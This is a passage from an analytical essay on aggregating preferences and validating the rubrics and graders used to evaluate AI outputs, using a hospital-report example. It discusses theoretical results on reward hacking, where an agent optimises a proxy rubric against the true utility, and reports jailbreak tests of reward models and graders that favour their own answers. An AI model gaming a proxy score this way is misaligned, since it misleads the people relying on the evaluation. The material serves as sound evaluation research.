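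The Borda count always gives an ordering, but it violates Arrow's last condition. Suppose 60 per cent of readers prefer the brief hospital report to the full one. The agent then produces a copy of the full report with typing errors, and everybody likes the copy less than the original.

| Report | Preferred to brief | Preferred to full | Preferred to full with errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
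| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Full | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Full with errors | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The full report now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about it. Halpern and colleagues warn that this is a particular risk with language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer. They also relay the classic criticism that the Borda count can favour bland responses over ones that some people love and others hate.

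Numerical ratings avoid the dependence on other candidates, and they also record how strongly people feel, which pairwise comparisons do not. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for poorer students. If 80 per cent rate this information −1 and 20 per cent rate it +10, the mean is +1.2, so a rubric would reward including it. In pairwise comparisons, 80 per cent vote to leave it out. They prove that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone, however many comparisons are collected.

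The drawback is that a small group with extreme views can now outweigh everyone else. That helps the poorer students here, but Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that catering to the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. A rubric avoids the Borda count only if its weights come from ratings. ARGO fits its rubrics to a reward model, so it inherits whatever that model learned from pooled comparisons.

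### Who is asked

No formula for combining stakeholders' answers can give weight to people who never took part. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) therefore treats who provides input as a separate question from what to ask them and how to combine their answers.

At the hospital, the manager is the client, the board will use the report, and accountants are the experts. The rural clinic's patients will never read the report, but they have the most to lose if it recommends closing the clinic. Accountants would probably write better criteria for the figures than the patients would, but accounting training gives them no special authority on how many miles a patient should travel to save a given sum.

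Developers have made this choice very differently. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, quote Anthropic as saying that it largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what counts as helpful or harmful. They note that OpenAI selected its data labellers partly for their agreement with its own researchers. Selecting for agreement makes the labels more consistent, but that consistency is then weak evidence that other people would agree.

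*CoVal* asked members of the public to judge answers to someone else's question. In one prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", without saying what those beliefs are. The core list includes affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally and socially legitimate as heterosexual ones. Only some parents who send this message would welcome that. The score measures what the crowd thinks the parent should be told. That may be the right standard for a public chatbot, but it is different from the parent's preference.

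### The latitude of whoever applies the criteria

Buyl and colleagues studied how much freedom people have when they apply principles that conflict. They call this *alignment discretion* and compare it to judicial discretion. For each pair of responses in two safety datasets, they asked GPT-4o which response better followed each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of pairs, and in the rest they either agreed or gave no guidance.

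When principles conflict, whoever labels the data has to decide which matters more. In Anthropic's dataset, human annotators usually put rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty above being helpful or protecting free speech, as one would expect in data about avoiding harm, though no principle won every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked about 37 per cent of the pairs of principles differently from the human annotators, and DeepSeek-V3 about 53 per cent.

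When the principles agreed, the annotators also went against them, in 28.9 per cent of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4 per cent in the other dataset. Buyl and colleagues call these judgements arbitrary, which seems too strong. Neither dataset came with a full list of principles, so the annotators may have been following other principles, and GPT-4o may have misread some responses. GPT-4o went against the consensus among principles less than 1 per cent of the time, but that consensus consisted of its own verdicts.

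Fixed weights remove some of this latitude. If disclosure is worth 20 points and tact is worth 10, the verifier cannot give tact more weight in a particular case. But whoever set the weights had to decide how much each criterion matters, and the verifier must still judge whether a blunt paragraph counts as tactful. A language model that reads a list of conflicting criteria and gives one overall score has nearly all of the original latitude.

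### Separate scores, spread and compromise

The simplest alternative is to report a score for each group. If a report earns 90 from the board's rubric and 40 from the ward heads', the manager can see a conflict that an average of 65 would hide. Hitzig and colleagues recommend reporting results by subgroup or under different weightings when a question is contested. But somebody still has to define the groups, and the ward heads may disagree among themselves. Small groups also give noisier averages.

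Separate scores are harder to use in training, which usually needs a single target. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that train several reward models for different groups. The system can then show users several answers, draft a statement that the groups might all accept, or vary its answers so that each view appears some of the time. Varying answers works better for a chatbot that answers the same question thousands of times than for a hospital that sends its board one report. Systems can also adapt to each user, at the risk of reinforcing what that user already thinks.

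Another option is to report the spread. The clear stance has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 8.8, which distinguishes it from a criterion that everyone rates between 0 and 2. To flag disagreement in a similar way, Siththaranjan and colleagues had a reward model predict a range of scores for each response. They trained it on comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labels showing which criterion each rater had used.

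They then tested it on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard model ranked the harmful answer above a safe one 25.1 per cent of the time. One version of the new model did so 32.1 per cent of the time when it used its average score, but only 13.4 per cent when it used the low end of its range. With the low end, it was slightly less accurate than the standard model at identifying helpful answers (66.2 per cent against 68.2). Applying the same cautious rule to a rubric would come close to giving a veto to whoever objects most. That makes sense for dangerous instructions, but it could stop the hospital's report from recommending anything about the clinic.

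The stakeholders could also meet and write a rubric together. Averaging can only adjust the weights of criteria that people have already proposed, but a discussion can produce new ones. Stakeholders who want answers to take a clear stance and those who oppose this might settle on "sets out both sides, then says which the evidence favours and how strongly". Perhaps nobody would have chosen this criterion alone, but it gives the first group a verdict and assures the second that the answer won't hide the other side.

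Such a rubric can be defended because stakeholders made it on fair terms, much as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose for their negotiated standards. This defence doesn't require the rubric to match anyone's preference ordering, or a score of −10 to mean the same thing for everyone. The groups can also agree on rules that averaging their scores would never produce, such as requiring any report that recommends closing a clinic to say how patients will reach another one.

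People can then dispute whether the terms were fair. The chair of the board may dominate the meeting, and the ward heads may agree because they want to keep their jobs. An evaluator could show each group some high-scoring reports, ask it privately whether it accepts the rubric, and publish any objections with the scores. Patients can be asked only if the hospital invites them.

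## Tests in which the oracle is itself a rubric

Nobody can observe the hospital manager's true utility U*, so an experimenter may use the scores from an expert-written rubric in its place and test how closely another rubric reproduces them. *ARCANE* is the clearest example because Masters and colleagues state their assumptions formally.

The framework has a stakeholder, a "manager" and workers. The manager is the language model that questions the stakeholder and writes the rubric. "Rubric writer" is a clearer name for it here, because the stakeholder is the hospital manager. The workers are other models that carry out the task with the rubric in their instructions. This arrangement is practical because a company that uses someone else's closed model can change its instructions but cannot retrain it.

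### Same order, different choice

Masters and colleagues count the system as aligned if the rubric score ranks outputs in the same order as U*. A ranking alone does not determine which risks the agent should take, so a rubric can meet this definition and still lead the agent to take the wrong risks, as happens with these three reports.

| Report | U* | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 0 | 0 |
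| Routine | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Excellent | 1 | 1 |

A safe method always produces the routine report, while an ambitious one produces the excellent report half the time and the unusable one otherwise. The ambitious method averages 0.5 under both U* and the rubric. The safe method scores 0.6 under U* but only 0.3 under the rubric, so an agent trained to raise its average rubric score will learn the ambitious method even though the hospital manager prefers the safe one.

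In best-of-N selection, the agent writes several reports and delivers the one with the highest score. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this procedure depends only on how the scores rank the reports, not on the distances between scores.

Training changes how often an agent produces each kind of report, so the distances between scores matter. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if the proxy's average is higher for one way of behaving and the true reward's average is higher for another. The paper proves that when the agent may randomise freely, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all ways of behaving exactly as the true reward does, or either the proxy or the true reward is constant. A less exact proxy can be unhackable if the agent has only a limited set of options, but the safe and ambitious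 methods cause a conflict even when they are the only two.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, work out what a proxy needs in order to rank whole AI systems correctly across many tasks. For a task x and an output y, it must have the form

proxy(x, y) = a × U*(x, y) + b(x)

where a is positive and the same for every task. The proxy may be generous on one task and strict on another, because b can vary, but a point has to be worth the same everywhere. If the stakeholder cares far more about a financial report than about a table plan for market vendors, the average rubric score can favour the wrong system even when each rubric orders the outputs for its own task perfectly.

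Whitfill and Slocum asked people which of two responses they preferred and how much they would hypothetically pay for the improvement. They used each kind of answer to choose between two models that differed on only three prompts, then compared the choice with the person's own preference between the models. A choice counted as correct if the person liked the chosen model at least as much as the other. Over 401 trials, the method that used the amounts was correct 90 per cent of the time, against 83 per cent for the method that used only the order. The order was often enough, since the methods disagreed in just 48 trials, but in those it was correct only 33 per cent of the time, against 92 per cent for the amounts.

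A proxy that ranks outputs correctly can also be slow to train on. Suppose the agent nearly always writes one of two mediocre reports, which the rubric scores 0.30 and 0.31. The rubric would give an excellent report 1, but the agent almost never writes one, so training changes its behavior slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of the scores raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. A less accurate proxy can therefore improve the agent faster if it separates the agent's usual outputs more widely.

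### What the calibration theorem needs

An appendix to *ARCANE* gives a guarantee that a scorer trained on a stakeholder's feedback will order outputs as U* does. The guarantee covers ratings, choices between pairs and choices from a list. For pairs, it assumes that the hospital manager's choices follow the formula that Siththaranjan and colleagues studied for pooled comparisons, with βU* as the scores. Under this formula, she picks the better report more often when the two differ more in U*, and a larger β means she follows U* more consistently. The scorer gives each report a number and predicts her choice with the same formula, using these numbers in place of βU*.

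Suppose she picks A 80 per cent of the time. Training penalises the scorer with the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever she picked. The average loss is 0.50 if the scorer predicts 80 per cent, 0.59 if it predicts 60 per cent and 0.64 if it predicts 95 per cent. The correct prediction gives the lowest average loss, and a scorer that makes it must give A a higher number than B, as U* does.

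The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Coverage: the reports used in training come from the same source as the reports scored later.
- Realisability: some setting of the scorer gives the correct probability for every comparison.
- A proper loss: the average penalty is lowest only at the correct probability, as with the logarithmic loss.

No scorer can have a lower average loss on a comparison than one that gives the correct probability. By realisability, some scorer gives the correct probability on every comparison. Any scorer with the lowest possible average loss must therefore also give the correct probabilities, except perhaps on comparisons that have no chance of arising, so its scores follow the same order as U*.

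The proof assumes that the stakeholder's feedback comes from U*. Suppose it comes instead from a gold rubric, G, that gives no credit for disclosing the hospital's shortfall. If we replace U* with G throughout the proof, every step still works, and the scorer also learns to give no credit for the disclosure. The theorem can guarantee that a scorer reproduces the gold rubric's order, but we have to assume that this order is right. Masters and colleagues argue that using gold rubrics loses no generality, because any other signal consistent with U* would teach the same order, but this is true only if gold rubrics are also consistent with U*.

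The formula for her choices is also doubtful. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone will prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Under the formula, the two improvements would count as equally large. A scorer trained this way could still rank both pairs correctly, so the objection is more serious for anyone who uses the sizes of the scores.

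The theorem also does not cover the rubric writer that Masters and colleagues tested. It applies to a scorer trained with a proper loss, whereas the rubric writer learned partly by imitation and partly by trial and error. The appendix treats the rubric writer's training separately.

### The experiment

Masters and colleagues used 219 tasks from *GDPval*, 175 for training and 44 for testing. Each task had its own gold rubric, usually with 9 to 12 criteria, and a language model played the stakeholder.

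The rubric writer was a small model, Qwen3-8B. It first learned to imitate example dialogues and gold rubrics. Then, in reinforcement learning, it proposed four rubrics for a task, and a worker produced an output using each one. The four outputs were scored against the gold rubric, and training made the model more likely to write the rubrics that had led to higher scores. The workers were copies of GPT-5, whose weights stayed fixed.

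The first two columns of results show the average gold-rubric score on the 44 test tasks. The last column shows how well each rubric ranked eight outputs.

| Rubric | One attempt | Best of eight | NDCG@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.58 | – |
| Written without questioning the stakeholder | – | – | 0.80 |
| Learned by imitation | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Learned by imitation and reinforcement | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
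| Gold rubric | 0.70 | 0.81 | – |

With eight attempts, the better learned rubric closed about 70 per cent of the gap between having no rubric and having the gold one. Most of that gain came from using the rubric to choose among the attempts. Giving it to the worker as an instruction raised the score of a single attempt only from 0.58 to 0.62.

The paper does not make entirely clear which rubric was used to select the outputs. The main text says each system selected an output using its own rubric, but an appendix defines the measure as the highest U* among the candidates, which would mean that the gold rubric was used for every system. If each system used its own rubric, the rise from 0.62 to 0.74 shows that the learned rubric can identify better outputs. The same rise would show only that the best of eight attempts is usually better than a single attempt if the gold rubric was used throughout.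 The first reading fits the results better, because the workers without a rubric did no better with eight attempts than with one, whereas the highest U* among eight attempts should nearly always be higher than the U* of a single attempt.

These averages treat U* as cardinal, although Masters and colleagues describe it as ordinal. Counting wins uses only the order of the scores. With eight attempts each, the rubric writer with reinforcement learning did better than the one without on 22 tasks, worse on 19 and the same on three. If each were equally likely to win each of the 41 untied tasks, the one with reinforcement learning would win at least 22 about 38 per cent of the time. The paper's Wilcoxon test, which also accounts for the size of the wins, gives a p-value of 0.018. The evidence that reinforcement learning helped therefore comes from its wins being larger than its losses, and is only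 as reliable as the gold rubric's scale.

### A ranking measure with a high floor

NDCG, or normalised discounted cumulative gain, comes from research on search engines. Its principle, as *Joint Upper & Lower Bound Normalization for IR Evaluation* (2022) explains, is that a relevant document should count for less the lower it appears in the results. In *ARCANE*, the learned rubric ranks eight outputs, and the measure adds up their U* scores with a discount that grows down the list:

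DCG = r₁/log₂(2) + r₂/log₂(3) + … + r₈/log₂(9)

Here rᵢ is the U* score of the output in place i. The first output's score counts in full, the second's at 63 per cent and the eighth's at 32 per cent. The NDCG is the sum divided by the sum for the perfect order, so a perfect ranking has an NDCG of 1.

A useless ranking still has an NDCG above 0, because a good output adds to the discounted sum even in last place. Suppose the eight true scores run from 0.9 down to 0.2 in steps of 0.1. The perfect order has a sum of 2.51. In a random order, each place holds an output worth 0.55 on average, so the sum averages 2.17 and the NDCG averages 0.87. Listing the outputs from worst to best gives an NDCG of 0.73.

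The best learned rubric in *ARCANE* also reached 0.87. That does not mean it ranked outputs at random, because the floor depends on how far apart the true scores are. If they were 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and three zeros, a random order would average only 0.72. *AssayBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the results of biological experiments, corrects for this with

adjusted NDCG = (NDCG − random NDCG) / (1 − random NDCG)

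and sets negative results to 0. The best learned rubric's result would become 0.05 with the evenly spaced scores and 0.54 with the other set. *ARCANE*'s table gives no random baseline, so readers cannot tell which is closer to the truth.

The systems are also hard to compare with one another, because each ranked eight outputs that its own workers had produced. If one rubric leads workers to write eight reports of similar quality, its floor will be higher and it will get a better NDCG without ranking them any better. The paper also reports that reinforcement learning reduced the average number of rank swaps among the top candidates from 2.20 to 2.13 per task, which suggests that the improvement was small where it matters most.

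The table offers little evidence that talking to the stakeholder helped. The untrained model's rubric scored 0.80 without any dialogue, and the imitation-trained model, which asked questions, scored 0.81. With 44 tasks and the reported spread, a difference of 0.01 could easily be chance. The score rose to 0.87 with reinforcement learning, but Masters and colleagues did not test that model without a dialogue. It may have asked better questions, or it may have learned what these experts tend to put in their rubrics, which would help even without a dialogue.

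### One rubric recovering another

The experiment shows that a small model can learn from 175 examples to write rubrics that partly recover experts' rubrics for new tasks, which is useful because expert rubrics are expensive. It is also a sensible first test, because a method that cannot recover a rubric known to exist is unlikely to do better with a hospital manager whose wishes are vague.

But the test could not reveal several ways a rubric can fail. The gold rubric gives every output a number, so U* is complete and transitive by construction. It is also a weighted sum, like the learned rubric, so the test could not include preferences that a weighted sum cannot express. And each task had only one U*, so stakeholders could not disagree.

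Verifier errors can even inflate the agreement between the gold and learned rubrics. Language models check 74 per cent of the 2,601 gold criteria. Suppose the model that checks "actionable recommendations" gives full marks to anything in a confident tone. If it applies both rubrics, both will give confident reports higher scores, and the two rankings will agree more closely because of the mistake. Masters and colleagues chose verifiers from different model families than the workers, which should reduce any tendency for a model to favour its own writing but does not correct an error that both rubrics share.

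They do offer evidence that the gold rubrics are reliable. The annotators who chose similar weights on 20 tasks also agreed on which criteria to include, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, a kappa of 0.82 means that the annotators agreed in 91 per cent of cases. This high agreement suggests that a gold rubric is more than one expert's personal opinion. However, some of it probably comes from the guidance the annotators shared, which told them to cover structure, correctness and quality and roughly how to divide the points. Kappa also goes up when both experts leave out the same thing, such as the shortfall.

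Masters and colleagues also acknowledge that the rubric writer could pick up criteria that correlate with high utility without causing it. For example, it might reward reports with many tables because careful workers tend to include them. A stakeholder reading the rubric could object to such a criterion, but testing against a gold rubric would not expose it as long as the outputs keep scoring well.

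### Two tests that disagree

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) also compares generated rubrics with expert ones, but tests agreement with human preferences separately. In its method, a language model drafts five rubrics and keeps the one whose criteria best separate a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then adds criteria for requirements and flaws that the draft missed, and removes criteria that weak or evasive answers could satisfy.

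For the comparison with experts, eight models answered each task, and each method's rubric and the expert rubric ranked the eight answers. None of these answers had been used to write the generated rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues report Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for random ones, so it avoids NDCG's high floor. The comparison with human preferences used pairs of responses from *RubricBench* and measured how often people preferred the response with the higher rubric score, leaving out pairs whose scores differed by 0.10 or less.

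*Rubricon* was compared with RRD, which repeatedly splits broad criteria into finer ones; a coding agent free to build rubrics by any method; and QSRG and OpenRubrics, two models trained to write rubrics. The correlations below are averages over four sets of tasks.

| Method | Correlation with expert rubrics | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Rubricon | 0.43 | 59.8% |
| RRD | 0.39 | 58.7% |
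| Coding agent | 0.32 | 59.3% |
| QSRG with example answers | 0.30 | 52.4% |
| QSRG | 0.25 | 52.9% |
| OpenRubrics | 0.17 | 57.5% |

*Rubricon* ranks first in both columns, but the order of the others changes. OpenRubrics is by far the worst at reproducing expert rubrics, yet it agrees with human preferences about five points more often than either version of QSRG, a gap roughly twice its standard error. Giving QSRG example answers and other reference material brought its rubrics closer to the experts' but did not improve its agreement with people's preferences.

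The design may explain some of this. The two columns use different tasks, and *RubricBench* consists of deliberately hard pairs. Each method also left out different pairs, and *Rubricon* left out about half of the comparisons. The top four methods score too closely on human preferences to rank with confidence. Still, someone who saw only the first column would have expected OpenRubrics to do worst in the second, and *ARCANE* has only the equivalent of the first column.

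Tkachenko and colleagues also compared their verifier's judgements with experts' on more than 3,400 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. The kappa was 0.58, well short of perfect agreement. As in *ARCANE*, the same verifier applied both the generated and the expert rubrics, so its errors could raise the correlations. Those errors could not raise the agreement with human preferences in the same way, because the people who compared the responses did not use the verifier.

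In a further experiment by Tkachenko and colleagues, the choice of verifier greatly affected the scores but not which model scored higher. They trained one copy of a model on *Rubricon*'s rubrics and another on RRD's, then used three verifiers to grade the same saved answers against physicians' rubrics from HealthBench. The copy trained on *Rubricon*'s rubrics led by about three points out of 100 with every verifier, but its own score was 74 with one, 68 with another and 57 with the third. A claim that the model met 74 per cent of what physicians want would therefore have depended on the choice of verifier.

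HealthBench also contains answers that people wrote. Tkachenko and colleagues used these as examples rather than as model answers because they did not score highly under HealthBench's own expert rubrics. The answers may leave out things that patients need to know, or the rubrics may require more than a good doctor would say. To find out which, someone would have to judge the answers without the rubrics.

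## What agreement with human judgements shows

Evaluators can test a rubric by having people judge outputs without a rubric and counting how often the rubric's scores agree with those judgements. This is more direct than comparing one rubric with another, but "85 per cent agreement with humans" can describe very different results, depending on what the people judged.

| What people judge | Example at the hospital | What high agreement supports |
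|---|---|---|
| A single criterion | Do the revenue totals match the source? | The verifier applies the criterion as a person would |
| A pair of outputs | Which of these two reports is better? | The score predicts an individual's choice |
| Several outputs, with a crowd's rankings combined | In what order does the board, on average, put these reports? | The score reproduces the group's combined order |
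| Whole AI systems | Which agent do hospitals prefer overall? | The average score puts the systems in the right order |

Good results at one level do not guarantee good results at another. For example, a verifier can perfectly apply every criterion in a rubric that leaves out what the manager cares about most.

### Single criteria

Agreement on single criteria bears on the fifth premise, that the verifier reads them correctly. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined whether small, cheap models could serve as verifiers, using GPT-4o's decisions as the reference. To check that reference, one annotator decided whether 100 responses met each of six criteria, without seeing GPT-4o's decisions. Across these 600 decisions, the weighted agreement between the annotator and GPT-4o was 90.9 per cent.

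Each rubric had two hard criteria, for firm requirements, weighted 3 each, and four soft ones, for qualities such as clarity, weighted 1 each. This weighting matters because hard criteria carried 60 per cent of the weight, but most disagreements concerned soft ones. If the annotator and GPT-4o agreed on every hard criterion, they agreed on only 77 per cent of the soft ones.

The audit also tested GPT-4o rather than the small judges. The small judge that Xie and colleagues later used in training matched GPT-4o on 87.5 per cent of weighted decisions in the same dataset. If that rate and GPT-4o's rate of agreement with the annotator both hold for the same decisions, the small judge could agree with the annotator on anywhere from 78 to 97 per cent of them. Agreement would be lowest if the small judge and the annotator never differed from GPT-4o on the same decision, and highest if they did so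 as often as possible.

Xie and colleagues also report 96.0 per cent agreement on "pairwise preference", but the annotator never said which of two responses was better. The researchers used the rubric's weights to add up the annotator's decisions for each response, then checked whether these totals favoured the same response as GPT-4o's. Both sets of totals use the same weights, so any error in the weights affects both in the same way.

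HealthBench has far more human data. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians on whether a response met a criterion. Two physicians judged most cases, and physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of all cases.

They marked criteria as met 77 per cent of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77 per cent of the time without reading anything. HealthBench therefore uses macro F1, which *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, also adopts because it counts "met" and "not met" equally. For "met", the formula is

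F1 = 2 × (times both say met) / (times the grader says met + times the physician says met)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The grader that always answers "met" scores 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro F1 is 0.44.

According to Borgohain and Mariathas, *HealthBench* reported a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1 as the grader and found that the model agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, with both rates ranging from 55 to 75 per cent. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version, later tested graders on 52 of the original cases, with slightly less favourable results. The graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians, who scored 0.728 against each other.

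Comparisons of this kind can mislead if the grader and the physicians are scored against different references. On the Japanese data, two physicians agreed with each other at 0.756, but they agreed at 0.858 and 0.898 with a set of adjudicated labels that settled their differences. A grader that scored 0.80 against the adjudicated labels would seem to beat the physicians if compared with 0.756, although both physicians scored higher against those labels.

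Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the causes of disagreement. Differences in how strictly physicians graded accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in decisions, so replacing the harshest graders would do little to reduce disagreement. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a case was ambiguously worded or lacked context, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Writing cases more clearly and with more context could therefore help, though these flaws explained only about 3 per cent of the variation.

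Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones. A test's agreement rate therefore depends on how many borderline cases it contains, which may help to explain the high agreement in Xie and colleagues' audit. For every question in their dataset, GPT-4o wrote one response meant to earn full marks and another meant to earn very few, and the researchers kept only the questions where GPT-4o's own grades matched those aims.

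### CoVal's validation study

Hitzig and colleagues tested whether *CoVal*'s scores predict how people rank whole responses. They recruited 982 raters, of whom 685 had taken part in the original study and 297 were newcomers from 31 countries. The test covered 140 questions, with three responses to each:

- the response that the crowd had ranked first in the original study
- a version that a language model had rewritten up to three times, adding something from the rubric each time
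- a version that a model had rewritten the same number of times to make it clearer and more helpful, without using the rubric

Each rater ranked the three responses for up to 20 questions. The researchers compared the scores with individual choices, leaving out ties, and then with a crowd ranking based on each response's average position. Concordance is the share of pairs that are in the same order in the scores and the crowd ranking.

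| Measure | *CoVal-full* | *CoVal-core* | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-scored response won an individual comparison | a little over 60% | a little over 60% | 50% |
| Concordance with the crowd, new responses | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Concordance with the crowd, original responses | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

The win rate was similar for returning and new raters, which suggests that the rubrics reflect more than the tastes of the people who wrote them.

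The lower concordance on the original responses is surprising because participants had written their criteria just after reading those responses. Hitzig and colleagues say the two sets are hard to compare because the original study had four responses with a wide range of scores, while the new one had three with a narrower range. But they also found that large score gaps predict people's choices better than small ones, so the wider range should have made the original responses easier to rank.

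The rewriting may explain this result. The version rewritten to fit the rubric probably scored highest for most questions, and it appears in two of the three pairs. If raters liked it best, the score would match their preferences in both. They may have liked it because it met the criteria, which would support *CoVal*, or because the additions made it look more thorough. The version rewritten without the rubric is a sensible control for this, but the reported results pool all three pairs, so they don't show how often people preferred one rewrite to the other. For responses not rewritten to fit a rubric, 0.61 and 0.58 may be better estimates of agreement.

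When the scores of two responses were close, people preferred the higher-scored one only slightly more often than chance. If the hospital's agent writes two reports that score 80 and 78, the manager has little reason to expect she will prefer the first. Small gaps can be more informative when two agents are compared over hundreds of tasks, because a slight but consistent advantage adds up.

### The accuracy ceiling

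When raters disagree, no score can match every choice, so a win rate of about 60 per cent is not as low as it sounds. If each rater picked the crowd's favourite 65 per cent of the time, a rubric that always scored that favourite higher would match 65 per cent of individual choices, and no rubric could do better.

Two raters would agree with each other even less often. Both would pick the crowd's favourite 42.25 per cent of the time (0.65 × 0.65) and both would reject it 12.25 per cent of the time (0.35 × 0.35), so they would agree 54.5 per cent of the time. A rubric could therefore agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still be 10.5 points below the 65 per cent ceiling.

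This also explains how *CoVal* can match the crowd on 75 per cent of pairs but individuals on only about 60 per cent. If raters pick the crowd's favourite 70 per cent of the time, the expected win rate is

0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60

The first term covers pairs that the rubric orders as the crowd does, and the second covers the rest. This rough reconstruction treats every pair as equally contested. It places *CoVal* about halfway between a coin toss, which would score 50 per cent, and a perfect predictor, which would score 70 per cent. Hitzig and colleagues plot how often their raters agreed with each other but do not give the number in the text, so readers cannot easily check the estimate.

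In *GDPval*, an automated grader and human experts each compared an AI system's work with a professional's. The grader compared the outputs directly and did not use a rubric score. When one judgement favoured an output and the other was a tie, that counted as half an agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues report 65.7 per cent agreement between the grader and the experts, and 70.8 per cent between experts.

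The grader falls short of the best possible agreement with experts by at least 5 points and perhaps by as many as 16. The size of the gap depends on how disagreement was spread across the comparisons, since experts agreed with each other 70.8 per cent of the time. If they were unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, no grader could agree with them more often than that. But if every comparison was equally contested, each expert picked the majority's favourite about 82 per cent of the time (leaving ties aside), and a grader that always picked it would agree with them equally often. The grader, which is based on GPT-5, also agreed less with experts about the work of OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to evidence that models often favour their own answers.

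A low ceiling on agreement can come from random disagreement or from a minority who consistently disagree with the majority. If the same 35 per cent of people disagree every time, as the ward heads might, a rubric that always matches the majority is wrong for them on every pair. Asking raters to judge some pairs again a few weeks later would help to separate these cases, because only the random disagreements would change.

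### Rankings of whole models

*PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) scored how accurately 25 models describe images, using more than 10,000 criteria that models had drafted and people had refined. The paper then compared its ranking of five of those models with their ranking on Vision Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. The two rankings were identical, which gives a Spearman correlation of 1.0.

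| Model | Rubric score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 51.8 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.6 |

Five models can be ranked in 120 different orders, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. But with so few models, the correlation would have dropped to 0.9 if MiMo-V2.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B, which are less than four points apart, had traded places on the leaderboard. Stronger models also tend to do better on many kinds of test, so the match does not show that people were voting for accurate descriptions. However, two older benchmarks for image descriptions agreed less well with the leaderboard, which suggests that not every test would have produced this result.

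Even a perfect ranking of models can hide many errors about individual outputs. Suppose two models, A and B, each describe three images.

| Image | People prefer | Rubric prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B |
| 2 | A | A |
| 3 | B | A |

People prefer model A's description for two of the three images, and the rubric also scores A higher on two, so both rank the models the same way. But they agree on only one image. A rubric like this might help someone choose between models, but it would often score the wrong description higher.

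Agreement with human judgements on one kind of comparison may not carry over to another. Hitzig and colleagues used *CoVal* to compare five models from the GPT-5 family, and the models that reason before answering scored higher than their chat versions. But their validation study asked people to rank variants of the same response, so it supports the ranking of models only if *CoVal* works as well on the larger differences in style and content between models.

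A model's rank may also change with the system around it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, imagine two clinics that use the same model. One relays the model's first answer, while the other makes it ask about medications and allergies before it recommends anything. Testing the model alone can't distinguish these systems. In their experiment, one instruction to help users check an answer raised one model's score to the top of the scale and had no measurable effect on another's. So an evaluator making a claim about the hospital's agent has to test that agent with the instructions and tools it will have in use.

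### Judgements with more than one defensible answer

A careful rater sometimes thinks more than one answer is reasonable, though the discussion so far has assumed a single answer to match. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can distort a test of automated judges.

Suppose a report recommends hiring permanent nurses but gives no timeline. Ten experts must decide whether it meets the criterion "actionable recommendations". All ten think both yes and no are defensible, but when forced to choose, eight give the report the benefit of the doubt and answer yes. One automated judge also rates both answers as defensible but outputs no when forced to choose, so it agrees with 20 per cent of the experts. Another rates yes as the only reasonable answer and agrees with 80 per cent. The usual test compares only the forced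 choices, so it selects the second judge, even though the first judge's assessment of the report matched the experts'.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. The final version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected using standard tests performed up to 31 per cent worse than those selected using the fuller ratings, though the typical loss may be much smaller.

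The fuller ratings would also help rubric authors. If most experts mark both answers as reasonable, the criterion probably needs rewriting, for example as "gives a date and a responsible person for each recommendation". If most mark only one answer but disagree about which, clearer wording may not be enough.

### A few costly errors

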